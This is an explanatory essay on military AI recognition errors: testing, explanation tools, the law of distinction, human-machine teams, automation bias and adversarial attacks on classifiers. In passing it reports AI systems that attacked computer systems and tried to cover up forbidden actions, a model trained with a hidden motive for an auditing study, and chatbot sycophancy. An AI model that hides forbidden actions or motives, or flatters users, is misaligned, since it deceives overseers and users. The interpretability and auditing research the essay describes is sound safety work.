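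The newest of these experiments suggests that strange errors may matter less to users than Dreyfuss and Raux found. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw it fail on complicated ones bid 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

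Anthis and colleagues think both patterns were equally easy to notice and so gave people a clear idea of the tool's limits. They would expect a larger effect if the errors depended on something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels, but nobody has tested this yet. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five failures on simple diagrams did lower bids more than five on complicated ones. Familiarity with AI may have weakened this tendency in everyone else. However, the bids do not show how accurately anyone could predict the tool's next failure, so the experiment is better evidence about trust than about foresight.

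A study of railway safety had similar results. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate a program that looks for people near the track. Ratings averaged about 95 out of 100 when it found everyone. They fell to about 75 when it missed people in an understandable way and to 69 when the misses made no sense, so most of the drop came from missing anyone at all.

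### Are current models easier to predict?

Nobody seems to have repeated these prediction experiments with the strongest models of late 2026. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI error. However, the accuracy of the shortcut that people rely on can still be checked, and on the whole it has not improved.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested three people and six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The models also tended to succeed on different problems, so an operator who knew one model well would have learned little about the others. The models' percentages may already be too low, because newer models have appeared and the leading models' visual scores have risen quickly on other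 tests.

A classifier can do well on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, so unfamiliarity is an unreliable guide to when it will fail. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models on distortions that they had probably never met in training. The best model did far better than the best person on pictures partly covered by stickers or geometric shapes, and about as well on others, such as mosaics. A scene that confuses a soldier may therefore cause a modern classifier no trouble.

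Operators could ask the machine how sure it is, as they would ask a colleague. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and remained so while working through tasks with several steps. More capable models were not consistently better at judging this. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill was a rather unreliable guide. A model could also do well on one task and badly on another that used the same data, so users had to check each task separately. Within a single task, however, models were more often right when they gave more extreme probabilities, even if the probabilities themselves were wrong.

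People who write a model's instructions also cannot easily foresee its behaviour. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and then predicted its character. Their predictions were better than chance, but they overestimated the traits they wanted and underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user.

### Testing a million cases

All of these people had only their intuition and a few examples to go on. The developer of a classifier can test it on a million pictures overnight, and the copy in the drone will have the same weights as the copy in the laboratory. An army can put a soldier through only perhaps a hundred realistic exercises, and the soldier learns from each of them and may behave differently when the danger is real.

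The difference in numbers matters most for rare errors. If a system has an error rate *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 tests without an error, one can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After a million, this bound falls to about 3 in a million. A developer can also sort the results by season, angle or type of vehicle to find where the failures occur. Nobody could have tested the crew of the Vincennes this way to measure how often they would mistake an airliner for a fighter. Psychologists had known for decades that expectation distorts what people see, but the Navy could not predict from this which ship would misidentify an aircraft, or which aircraft it would be.

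Stadelmann (2025) argues in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that errors which look nonsensical are to be expected given how the program learned. Training is like drawing a smooth curve through a set of points. The curve is nearly right where the points are close together, but it can be far from the truth in a wide gap, where no points constrain it. The program still returns an answer there, with no sign that the input is unlike its training data. Stadelmann's examples include the altered surgeon riddle, where "the mother" is by far the most common answer in the texts the model learned from.

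Another of Stadelmann's examples shows that errors which surprise a user can follow from simple arithmetic. A program for inspecting products judges about 95% of single pictures correctly, but checking one large product can take 30 pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per product is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. The chance is lower if the program tends to fail on several pictures of the same product. A user told only that the program is 95% accurate would think it broken, though its developer could have predicted the result.

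This is a good argument against calling such errors random, but they are harder to foresee than it first suggests. Someone who had looked through the 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies could have predicted the trouble with snow, but nobody can look through half a million hours of drone footage that way. A gap in the data is also hard to notice unless one already suspects what is missing. Stadelmann accepts too that it is hard to tell whether any particular answer is wrong, and that developers have to measure performance by experiment because no theory predicts it.

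A second program may help predict a classifier's errors. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained one to separate a classifier's humanlike errors from its non-human ones, and relate it to "assessor models", which predict how another model will do on new cases. Such a program can use patterns that no operator would see. But it also learns from examples, so it may be least reliable in the same unfamiliar conditions as the classifier.

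### Where testing falls short

A test result holds for new pictures only if they resemble the test pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier errs on 1% of pictures without snow and 40% of pictures with it. If 1% of the test pictures show snow, the measured error rate is about 1.4%. In a winter campaign where 90% of the pictures show snow, it is about 36%. Testers would have foreseen this increase if they had thought to report results with and without snow separately. The Air Force's missile recogniser shows how much actual accuracy can differ from expected accuracy.

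A program can work exactly as it did in testing and still give a wrong answer because the situation is different. CSIS's *Help Wanted* describes a hypothetical program that learned to identify enemy tanks very accurately from pictures of Russian ones. It becomes dangerous when a coalition partner also uses Russian tanks. No number of test pictures would reveal this problem, because the labels in the test would be correct. A soldier who knows who is fighting on which side could foresee the error without understanding the program's arithmetic, as long as someone had explained that it treats Russian tanks as enemy tanks. CSIS therefore recommends training soldiers to recognize when such assumptions no longer hold.

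Updates can also make earlier experience misleading. Bansal and colleagues describe a related study in which a new version of a program was more accurate than the old one but made errors in different cases. Users kept trusting it where the old version had been reliable, and the combined results of user and program could get worse. An operator who has spent months learning where a drone's recognition software fails may have to start again after each retraining, whereas human colleagues seldom change so suddenly.

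Errors are hardest to foresee when an enemy is looking for them. A test estimates how often a program fails on pictures that nobody chose to be difficult, but an enemy needs to find only one failure that can be repeated. If a program fails on one picture in a million, a test of a million random pictures has a 37% chance of including no failures. Testing the linear tank-and-truck classifier with random changes, for instance, would have given no warning of the computed change that reverses its answer.

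Developers can and should search for failures themselves, but they have to guess which tricks an enemy will think of and be able to carry out. A classifier's consistency makes it easy to test, but it also helps the enemy. An enemy who captures one drone can try disguises on its software as often as its makers tested it, and what works on that copy will probably work on every other drone running the same version. Enemies also study soldiers' habits and have always used decoys and false messages, but they cannot run thousands of tests on a lookout to find out which disguises work.

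## Are machine errors harder to explain afterwards?

Suppose a recognition program labels a bus "missile launcher", an officer approves the strike, and the passengers die. The people who ask why need different answers. The operator has to decide whether to trust the next label. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher quoted by Popular Science, doubts that soldiers can judge a machine's recommendation if they don't know what led to it. The commander has to decide whether to ground every drone running the same software. Investigators want a cause that someone can fix, and a court wants to know what the people involved knew and could have checked. The passengers' families may want all of these answers, and an admission that somebody did wrong.

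An explanation can be good enough for one person and useless to another. "It often fails on vehicles seen from above at dusk" would be enough for the operator, though it gives no reason. A complete record of the program's arithmetic would explain the label exactly, but nobody could interpret its millions of multiplications.

### What can investigators recover from a classifier?

To explain a classifier's error, investigators first need the picture it classified. If the drone transmitted the picture or a ground station stored it, they can run it through the same version of the program and get the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. The inquiry into the Vincennes could replay the ship's data but could not rerun the crew's decisions. However, a drone that explodes on its target destroys everything it has not transmitted, and without the picture investigators can explain little.

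Investigators who have the picture can change one thing in it and run the program again. If removing a tarpaulin from the roof of the bus changes the label to "bus", the error in that picture depended on the tarpaulin. Inquiries into human errors have no evidence this direct. The test can still mislead investigators when a label has several causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program labels the bus a "launcher" whenever a total score is above zero. The tarpaulin adds 3, a column of army lorries nearby adds 3, and the windows of the bus subtract 2, so the total is 4. Removing either the tarpaulin or the lorries lowers it to 1, which leaves the label unchanged. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both lowers the total to −2 and corrects the label. Editing the picture may also add seams or odd textures that change the label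 by themselves.

Someone also has to think of the tarpaulin as a possible cause. A *heat map* can help by colouring the parts of a picture that most influenced the score. Some methods calculate this influence from the score's gradient, while others hide parts of the picture and record how the score changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used the hiding method on their wolf classifier in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 students who knew some machine learning. Before seeing the heat maps, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

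Snow was an easy case because it covers a large area and is easy to name. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the roof of the bus is highlighted, the cause could be the tarpaulin, its colour or the shape under it. Heat maps help least with invisible alterations. In the linear tank-and-truck example, every change had the same tiny effect, so an accurate map would show the same faint colour everywhere.

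Some heat maps also look convincing but are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, which destroyed what it had learned. Some kinds of map changed, as they should have, but others hardly changed even when the upper layers were random. They still showed a neat outline of the object because the methods that made them were mostly tracing edges in the picture. An investigator with such a map might conclude that the program had based its answer on the bus when it had used the lorries.

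### Looking inside the network

Investigators can also examine the numbers that pass between a network's layers. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one thing from these numbers, such as whether a vehicle has windows. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations, so what a probe finds may not cause the network's behaviour. A probe could find the extra leg on the five-legged animals, but the model hardly used it. Likewise, finding the bus's windows with a probe would not show that they affected the label.

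For years, many researchers hoped to replace such partial readings with a full account of what every component of a network does. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's language models work internally, has turned to work that can help with safety sooner. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. One reason for the change is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know what caused this, much as they do in a military inquiry. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

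Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two extra copies of the model. One copy describes a piece of that activity, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activity is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original activity.

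Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who had the paper's tool but not the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other ways of examining the model. The tool was a large improvement, but most attempts with it still failed.

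The descriptions can also be false, and sometimes mention words that were never in the text the model had read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training does not require a description to be true, or even readable, and that Anthropic found most of the claims in the descriptions implausible. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. A court would more often need a single specific claim, such as that the program mistook the tarpaulin for a missile tube, and the descriptions are least reliable on single claims. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

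These tools are for language models, and image classifiers may be easier to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, an older image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but with later improvements in design, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, an investigator could look up which neurons responded to the bus and get a list of possible causes to test. The list would leave out any features the network still used that people have no words for.

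### Are people's own explanations better?

An officer who mistook a bus for a launcher can say why, and the answer will probably make sense, but it may still be wrong. The classic paper on this, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), describes a study in which 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings and explain their choice. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

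People may also credit the wrong cause even when they have seen the right one. Nisbett and Wilson retell an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier gave a hint by casually setting a cord in motion, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. He had earlier shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord, which did not help. All of these people said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

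Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause. In another of their studies, students read a distressing scene from a novel, and some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage did not detectably change how strongly the scene affected them. But 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect, and students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same thing.

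If so, people's explanations should be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as the causes of context-driven errors often are. The lookout who fired on the white saloon would blame the radio warning, probably correctly, and so would anyone who heard what happened. But people may miss a mundane cause when a more dramatic one seems plausible. If the coordinator on the Vincennes read the range as the altitude, he might sincerely have remembered a diving fighter.

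Critics of these studies objected that some used unsuitable statistical tests and that people do have some access to the causes of their choices. Picking stockings also matters far less than deciding to fire, so the shoppers had little reason to pay attention to how they chose.

Models that explain themselves in words have a similar weakness. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model can work out this way, the less an investigator can rely on its written reasoning to contain the real cause of a mistake.

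People also overestimate how well they understand one another. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) asked participants how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a particular decision. Participants then explained the process and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more for human decisions, so they had overrated their understanding of people more than of algorithms. The researchers think this happens because people assume that others decide as they would.

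Human errors are therefore harder to explain than they seem, but alien errors can also be hard to explain, for a different reason. Investigators can quickly think of a likely cause for an officer's error, such as a warning about launchers, but they cannot repeat the moment without the warning to see what changes. With a classifier, they can test any cause they think of in seconds, but they may never think of the right one if it is a feature that no person would use. Machine errors with humanlike causes should be the easiest to explain, because investigators can both guess the cause and test it.

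### Can a machine make a reasonable mistake?

The *principle of distinction*, a basic rule of the law of war, forbids armed forces to direct attacks against civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken attack breaks it. Some argue that it does, because the treaties state the rule without mentioning state of mind. Others argue that directing an attack at someone implies intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake about who they are does not breach the rule. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds modest support for excusing such mistakes. A commission that ruled on claims from the Eritrea-Ethiopia war looked for signs that shelling was deliberate or indiscriminate before calling it unlawful. Israel, New Zealand and the United States officially interpret the rule as requiring intent.

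A mistake is honest if the commander believed the target was lawful. It is reasonable if a competent commander with the same information could have believed it too. The commander must also have taken every feasible precaution, including checking the target as far as time allowed.

This standard is close to the definition of a humanlike error, so alien errors fit it badly. A program has no beliefs, so its mistakes cannot be honest or dishonest. No reasonable person would mistake a bus in clear view for a missile launcher. If a court judged the program as it would judge a soldier, it could excuse humanlike errors even if the program made them every day, but it could not excuse any alien error, however rare.

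A court can apply the standard to the commander instead, but then nobody may be punished for the program's error. An officer who saw only the label and the coordinates might honestly and reasonably have trusted a program with an excellent test record. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) called this kind of problem a *responsibility gap*. On this view, nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly blamed for everything it does. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made a similar argument against fully autonomous weapons in *Mind the Gap* (2015).

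Pacholska replies that the gap exists but that AI did not create it. In Pacholska's example, a system guarding a military base detects a group approaching in the dark. They are villagers fleeing an attack. They carry machetes for protection and do not respond to warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska sees no breach if no other check was feasible, and considers it legally irrelevant whether the false information came from a program or the sentries. In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without anyone checking. Pacholska holds that the commander committed a breach by using such a system, and that the state is responsible because the commander acts for it.

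Almost anyone might have misidentified the villagers, so a check by sentries did not save them. A check would have saved the passengers on the bus, because one look at a clear picture would have revealed the mistake. If the commander had time to look, the failure to check is harder to excuse because the program's error was so strange.

Other scholars also deny that the strangeness of machines is a legal problem in itself. Wood (2025) argues that critics misunderstand what the principle of distinction requires when they call autonomous weapons inherently indiscriminate for being unpredictable. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the claim that machines can never obey the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* compares machines' compliance with that of human soldiers.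 In such a comparison, a strange mistake counts against a weapon no more than an ordinary mistake that does the same harm.

The people who approved and fielded the system never saw the bus. To judge their conduct, a court would want to know whether the tests had included buses seen from above, how often the program failed on them, and whether anyone told the commander. Investigators can answer these questions from test records even if nobody ever learns which pixels misled the program. The cause still matters in some cases, because reviewers could have found a gap in the training data but not a change that an enemy made to the program after their review.

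Blaming the commander for fielding the system can also be unfair. Pacholska gives the example of a complex autonomous weapon that passes its legal review, then malfunctions in conditions just like those in its tests. Pacholska proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, so that the state would answer directly for what they do and its responsibility would not depend on the commander's guilt. This would require a new reading of the law, and it concerns weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which did not exist when Pacholska wrote.

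Pacholska leaves open whether false intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error. Lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from technical errors as a breach, and Pacholska warns against putting every AI malfunction in that category. Armed forces would have an incentive to do so, since a mistake nobody can understand is easy to present as a breakdown. But a classifier that labels a bus "launcher" is usually working as its training left it, unlike a missile with a jammed fin, and people chose the training data and approved the trained system.

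The families may learn little from any of this. States often pay compensation without admitting legal responsibility, and Pacholska notes that they do so even for obvious violations, so families cannot tell from a payment whether an attack was lawful. Even when an explanation exists, it may not reach them, as with the unpublished inquiry into the school in Minab.

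## Are machine errors harder to guard against?

Armies expect soldiers to make mistakes and have routines to catch them. A second person looks at the target, and identification rules list what a soldier must confirm before firing. Units rehearse so that crews make their likely mistakes in training first. Commanders delay a shot when they can, because a few more minutes may bring better evidence. All of these routines grew out of experience with human errors, and some work much better than others against alien errors.

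Identification rules work when they require evidence from a source the error has not affected. A friend-or-foe signal or a list of protected buildings can stop a wrong strike even when the reason for the wrong label is strange. Rules about lookalikes are less useful because they cover only the mistakes people expect. An army can teach its pilots to tell a Black Hawk helicopter from a Hind, but nobody writes a rule for a classifier that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

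Some rules also depend on the label they are supposed to check. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Army required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually. But according to Brookings, crews typically leave the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. The system had labeled the British Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the same mistake could still put an aircraft in the automatic category under the new rule. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons leaves a wider gap, because it does not cover programs that only recommend targets.

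Rehearsal prepares crews for mistakes that an instructor can think of. An instructor can easily stage a false radio warning, but can stage an alien error only if they already know of one, perhaps from the developer's tests. Practice can still teach a general habit of checking. Breaking Defense describes work on Patriot by John Hawley, an army psychologist who argues that more automation calls for more expertise in the crew. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

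Delay may do more to correct some alien errors than human ones. The Kabul analysts had eight hours, but they interpreted each new event to fit what they already believed. A simple classifier processes each picture separately, so an error caused by an odd angle may disappear when the drone moves, although one caused by a tarpaulin will last as long as the tarpaulin is there. The defence researcher Larry Lewis, whom Brookings cites, recommends "tactical patience" partly for this reason. An unmanned system can wait or move closer because the army risks only a machine.

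### How much does a second observer help?

A second observer is useful only to the extent that the two observers make different mistakes. If each errs on a share *p* of cases and their error consistency is κ, both err on

*p*² + κ*p*(1 − *p*).

This is just the definition of κ, rearranged for two observers who are equally accurate. The term *p*² is the overlap one would expect by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap. With an error rate of 5%, it gives these results:

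| κ | Cases on which both err | Share of one observer's errors that the other gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 19% |

Pairs of networks have scored as high as about 0.8 in experiments, pairs of people about 0.33, and a person paired with a network often 0.1 or less. At those values, a person would get right about 85% of the pictures that a network gets wrong, but only about 64% of those that another person gets wrong. So the strangeness of a network's errors is an advantage here. (The measured values come from everyday photographs and drawings, and nobody has published them for military images.)

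When two observers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The safest rule is to fire only if both classify the target as hostile. This avoids having to decide whom to believe, but the army gives up more real targets. Observers whose errors overlap less prevent more wrong strikes under this rule, but they also block more correct ones. If the same error rates apply to real targets, at least one observer will miss 9.75% of them at κ = 0, compared with 5.95% at κ = 0.8.

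Liu and colleagues tried a different rule on their CIFAR-10 photographs. They kept the classifier's answer when its confidence was high and used a person's answer when its confidence was low. This raised accuracy from 84.96% to 90.05% for one classifier, even though the human labels alone were less accurate than that classifier. Using the best second classifier instead of a person raised accuracy only to 87.33%, while using the majority vote of three people raised it to 93.15%.

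But someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 95.82% with a single set of human labels. The rule therefore missed more than half of the possible gain, because it can correct an error only when the classifier's confidence is low. A rule like this would have failed with the Air Force's missile recogniser, which had 90% confidence but only 25% accuracy.

Studies of medical diagnosis provide similar evidence. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out.

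### Teams that do worse than their better member

The formula assumes that each observer judges alone. In practice, the person usually sees the machine's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

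The result depended on who was stronger. If people were better than the AI, the team outdid both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, which makes the pattern easy to see:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
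| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the person and the AI had made unrelated errors on the hotel reviews, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time. Working together, they were right only 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the machine.

This is awkward for armies that plan to keep a person in charge of ever better recognition programs. The better the program, the more likely the person's changes are to lower average accuracy. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a human check that adds errors in a few easy cases may still be worth having if it stops a strike on a bus.

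Studies of newer AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this was a correlation across very different experiments.

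### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

Because of automation bias, a person may act on a machine's wrong recommendation, or may fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Three recent experiments with military participants tested parts of an assumption that writers on military AI often make, that soldiers will do both. The experiments found less automation bias than one might expect.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, they received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for young people with some university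 education who had taken the same test in 2022.

Those percentages understate the bias because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but so may the cadets' greater knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, and call this *algorithm aversion*, an unwillingness to rely on a machine. That number is harder to interpret because it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. The analysis covers 516 trials, about as many as one would expect if it counted every easy round with AI advice.

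*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object, and could click a mouse to shoot. Some films carried labels like those a recognition program produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference. In one comparison of clear films, the cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with right labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones.

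The researchers then blurred and darkened the films, expecting the labels to matter more, but again found no significant effect. Only 27 cadets took part in that round, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, think the cadets trusted their own eyes. They warn against concluding that labels would have no effect in real combat.

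The largest of the three, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system. Its participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

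This is evidence against blind trust in machines, but it doesn't show that the participants would have caught the machine's errors. A person who distrusts right and wrong recommendations equally will block both at the same rate. The study also compared trust in machines with trust in human officers, which may itself be too high.

### Rare errors, little time and no picture

In the West Point experiment, the advice was wrong at random, so the cadets often saw bad advice. A fielded system might be wrong once in a thousand cases. An officer who checks 50 of its labels a day would see one error every 20 days, and would have to be alert that day to catch it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people follow wrong advice more often when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So improving a program can make people less likely to catch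 its remaining errors.

Major General Michael Vane, quoted in Breaking Defense, described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic." Paul Scharre says an inattentive person in such a job provides only "the illusion of human judgment."

Automation can also weaken the checks people make on one another. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews whose automated system gave them wrong cues. They followed those cues more often than crews with a paper checklist made the corresponding mistake. They also talked less before deciding, which can make a second crew member much less useful as a check.

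Checking targets also takes time. Shereshevsky contrasts a human team that might find 100 lawful targets in a year with a program that might offer 50 a day. If officers had spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war in Iran, they would have needed 167 hours, or seven teams working around the clock. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps with the Maven software needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 probably never looked at a target, but a smaller staff still means fewer people who might notice something odd.

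Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from a program called Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

Even an attentive officer with plenty of time can check little without the picture. Someone who receives only the words "missile launcher" and a pair of coordinates will be wrong whenever the program is. In the formula, κ is then 1, both err on exactly *p* of the cases, and the second observer catches no errors. An absurd error does not look absurd in this form, because "missile launcher" is an ordinary report from a targeting program.

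The program may also determine what people see. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left and a commander whose screen shows a single building highlighted by an AI. The commander can reject that building but cannot consider options the AI never presented. Human review of a program's alerts can therefore catch false alarms but not omissions, such as failing to mark a family beside the target.

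One remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the label, as the West Point experiment did. That keeps their errors separate from the machine's, so the figures in the table apply again. It also takes longer, and saving time is part of the reason for buying the machine.

### One mistake in every copy

Armies buy recognition software for whole fleets, and every copy has the same weights. If a new paint scheme on an ambulance makes one drone misclassify it, every other drone in the fleet can make the same error. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which many units fail at once from the same cause.

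Common-mode failures bunch errors together without changing their average number. If 100 human crews each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging the ambulance, about one will misjudge it, and the chance that ten or more will is below one in a million. With 100 copies of a program that misreads 1% of vehicle types, the average is the same, but nearly all the copies may be right about one type and nearly all wrong about another. Differences in angle and light would spread the errors out somewhat.

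Human crews are seldom fully independent either. On the Vincennes, everyone in the room saw the same wrong label on a large display, and over Kabul all the analysts were watching for a white Corolla. But a false belief has to spread between people through orders and reports, so a commander can interrupt it by asking a crew that has not heard it, such as the crew of the Sides, which is much more useful than asking a second drone from the same fleet.

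One advantage of identical software is that once somebody has found and fixed an error, an update can remove it from every drone. An army cannot correct a bad habit in all its soldiers that quickly.

Identical copies of a classifier help an enemy more than anyone else, because the enemy can test disguises on a captured drone or a stolen file. This testing takes only computer time and gives the defender no warning. If one disguise in 100,000 works, a search through a million will find about ten.

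A disguise that works can then be worth reusing. If the fleet flies 200 missions a day and the army needs 30 days to notice the problem and install an update, it will fly 6,000 missions with the weakness. The update may not remove it, since attacks on one network often work on a newly trained one too. But the enemy still has to make the disguise work in real light and from real distances, and the printed patches in RAND's test mostly failed under those conditions.

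### Technical defences

The best-studied defence is *adversarial training*, which trains the classifier on attacked images. At each step, the developer searches for the alteration that most increases the penalty, then adjusts the weights *w* to lower the penalty on the altered image. In symbols, the aim is to find

min over *w* of the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the ordinary goal of training.

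Training networks to resist attack helps a great deal but leaves many errors. On CIFAR-10, with alterations of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, Salvatore and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0% for a standard network and 43.21%, 60.04% and 71.07% for three networks trained to resist attack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, but their network still fails on more than a quarter of the attacked images.

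The true figures could be lower still, because nobody can try every permitted alteration. Researchers instead run a standard set of strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. A better attack might cause errors on some of those too. The 8-step limit also matters little outside a computer.

Another defence is to have the classifier give no answer when an input is unfamiliar. The obvious method is to withhold any answer whose confidence is below some threshold, but Salvatore and colleagues' results show why this is difficult. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on ordinary photographs, and gradient search easily finds static that they label with more than 90% confidence. Robust networks are only about 60% to 70% confident on photographs that they get right. With a 90% threshold, a standard network would therefore still label some static, and a robust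 one would withhold many correct answers.

A separate program that looks for unfamiliar inputs might do better. But people would still have to deal with each input it rejects, and an enemy could overload them by making many harmless vehicles look strange.

A different network makes a weak second observer because networks share too many errors, even when their designs and training labels differ. The best second classifier that Liu and colleagues found improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points, while adding a less accurate person improved it by 2.7 to 5.1 points.

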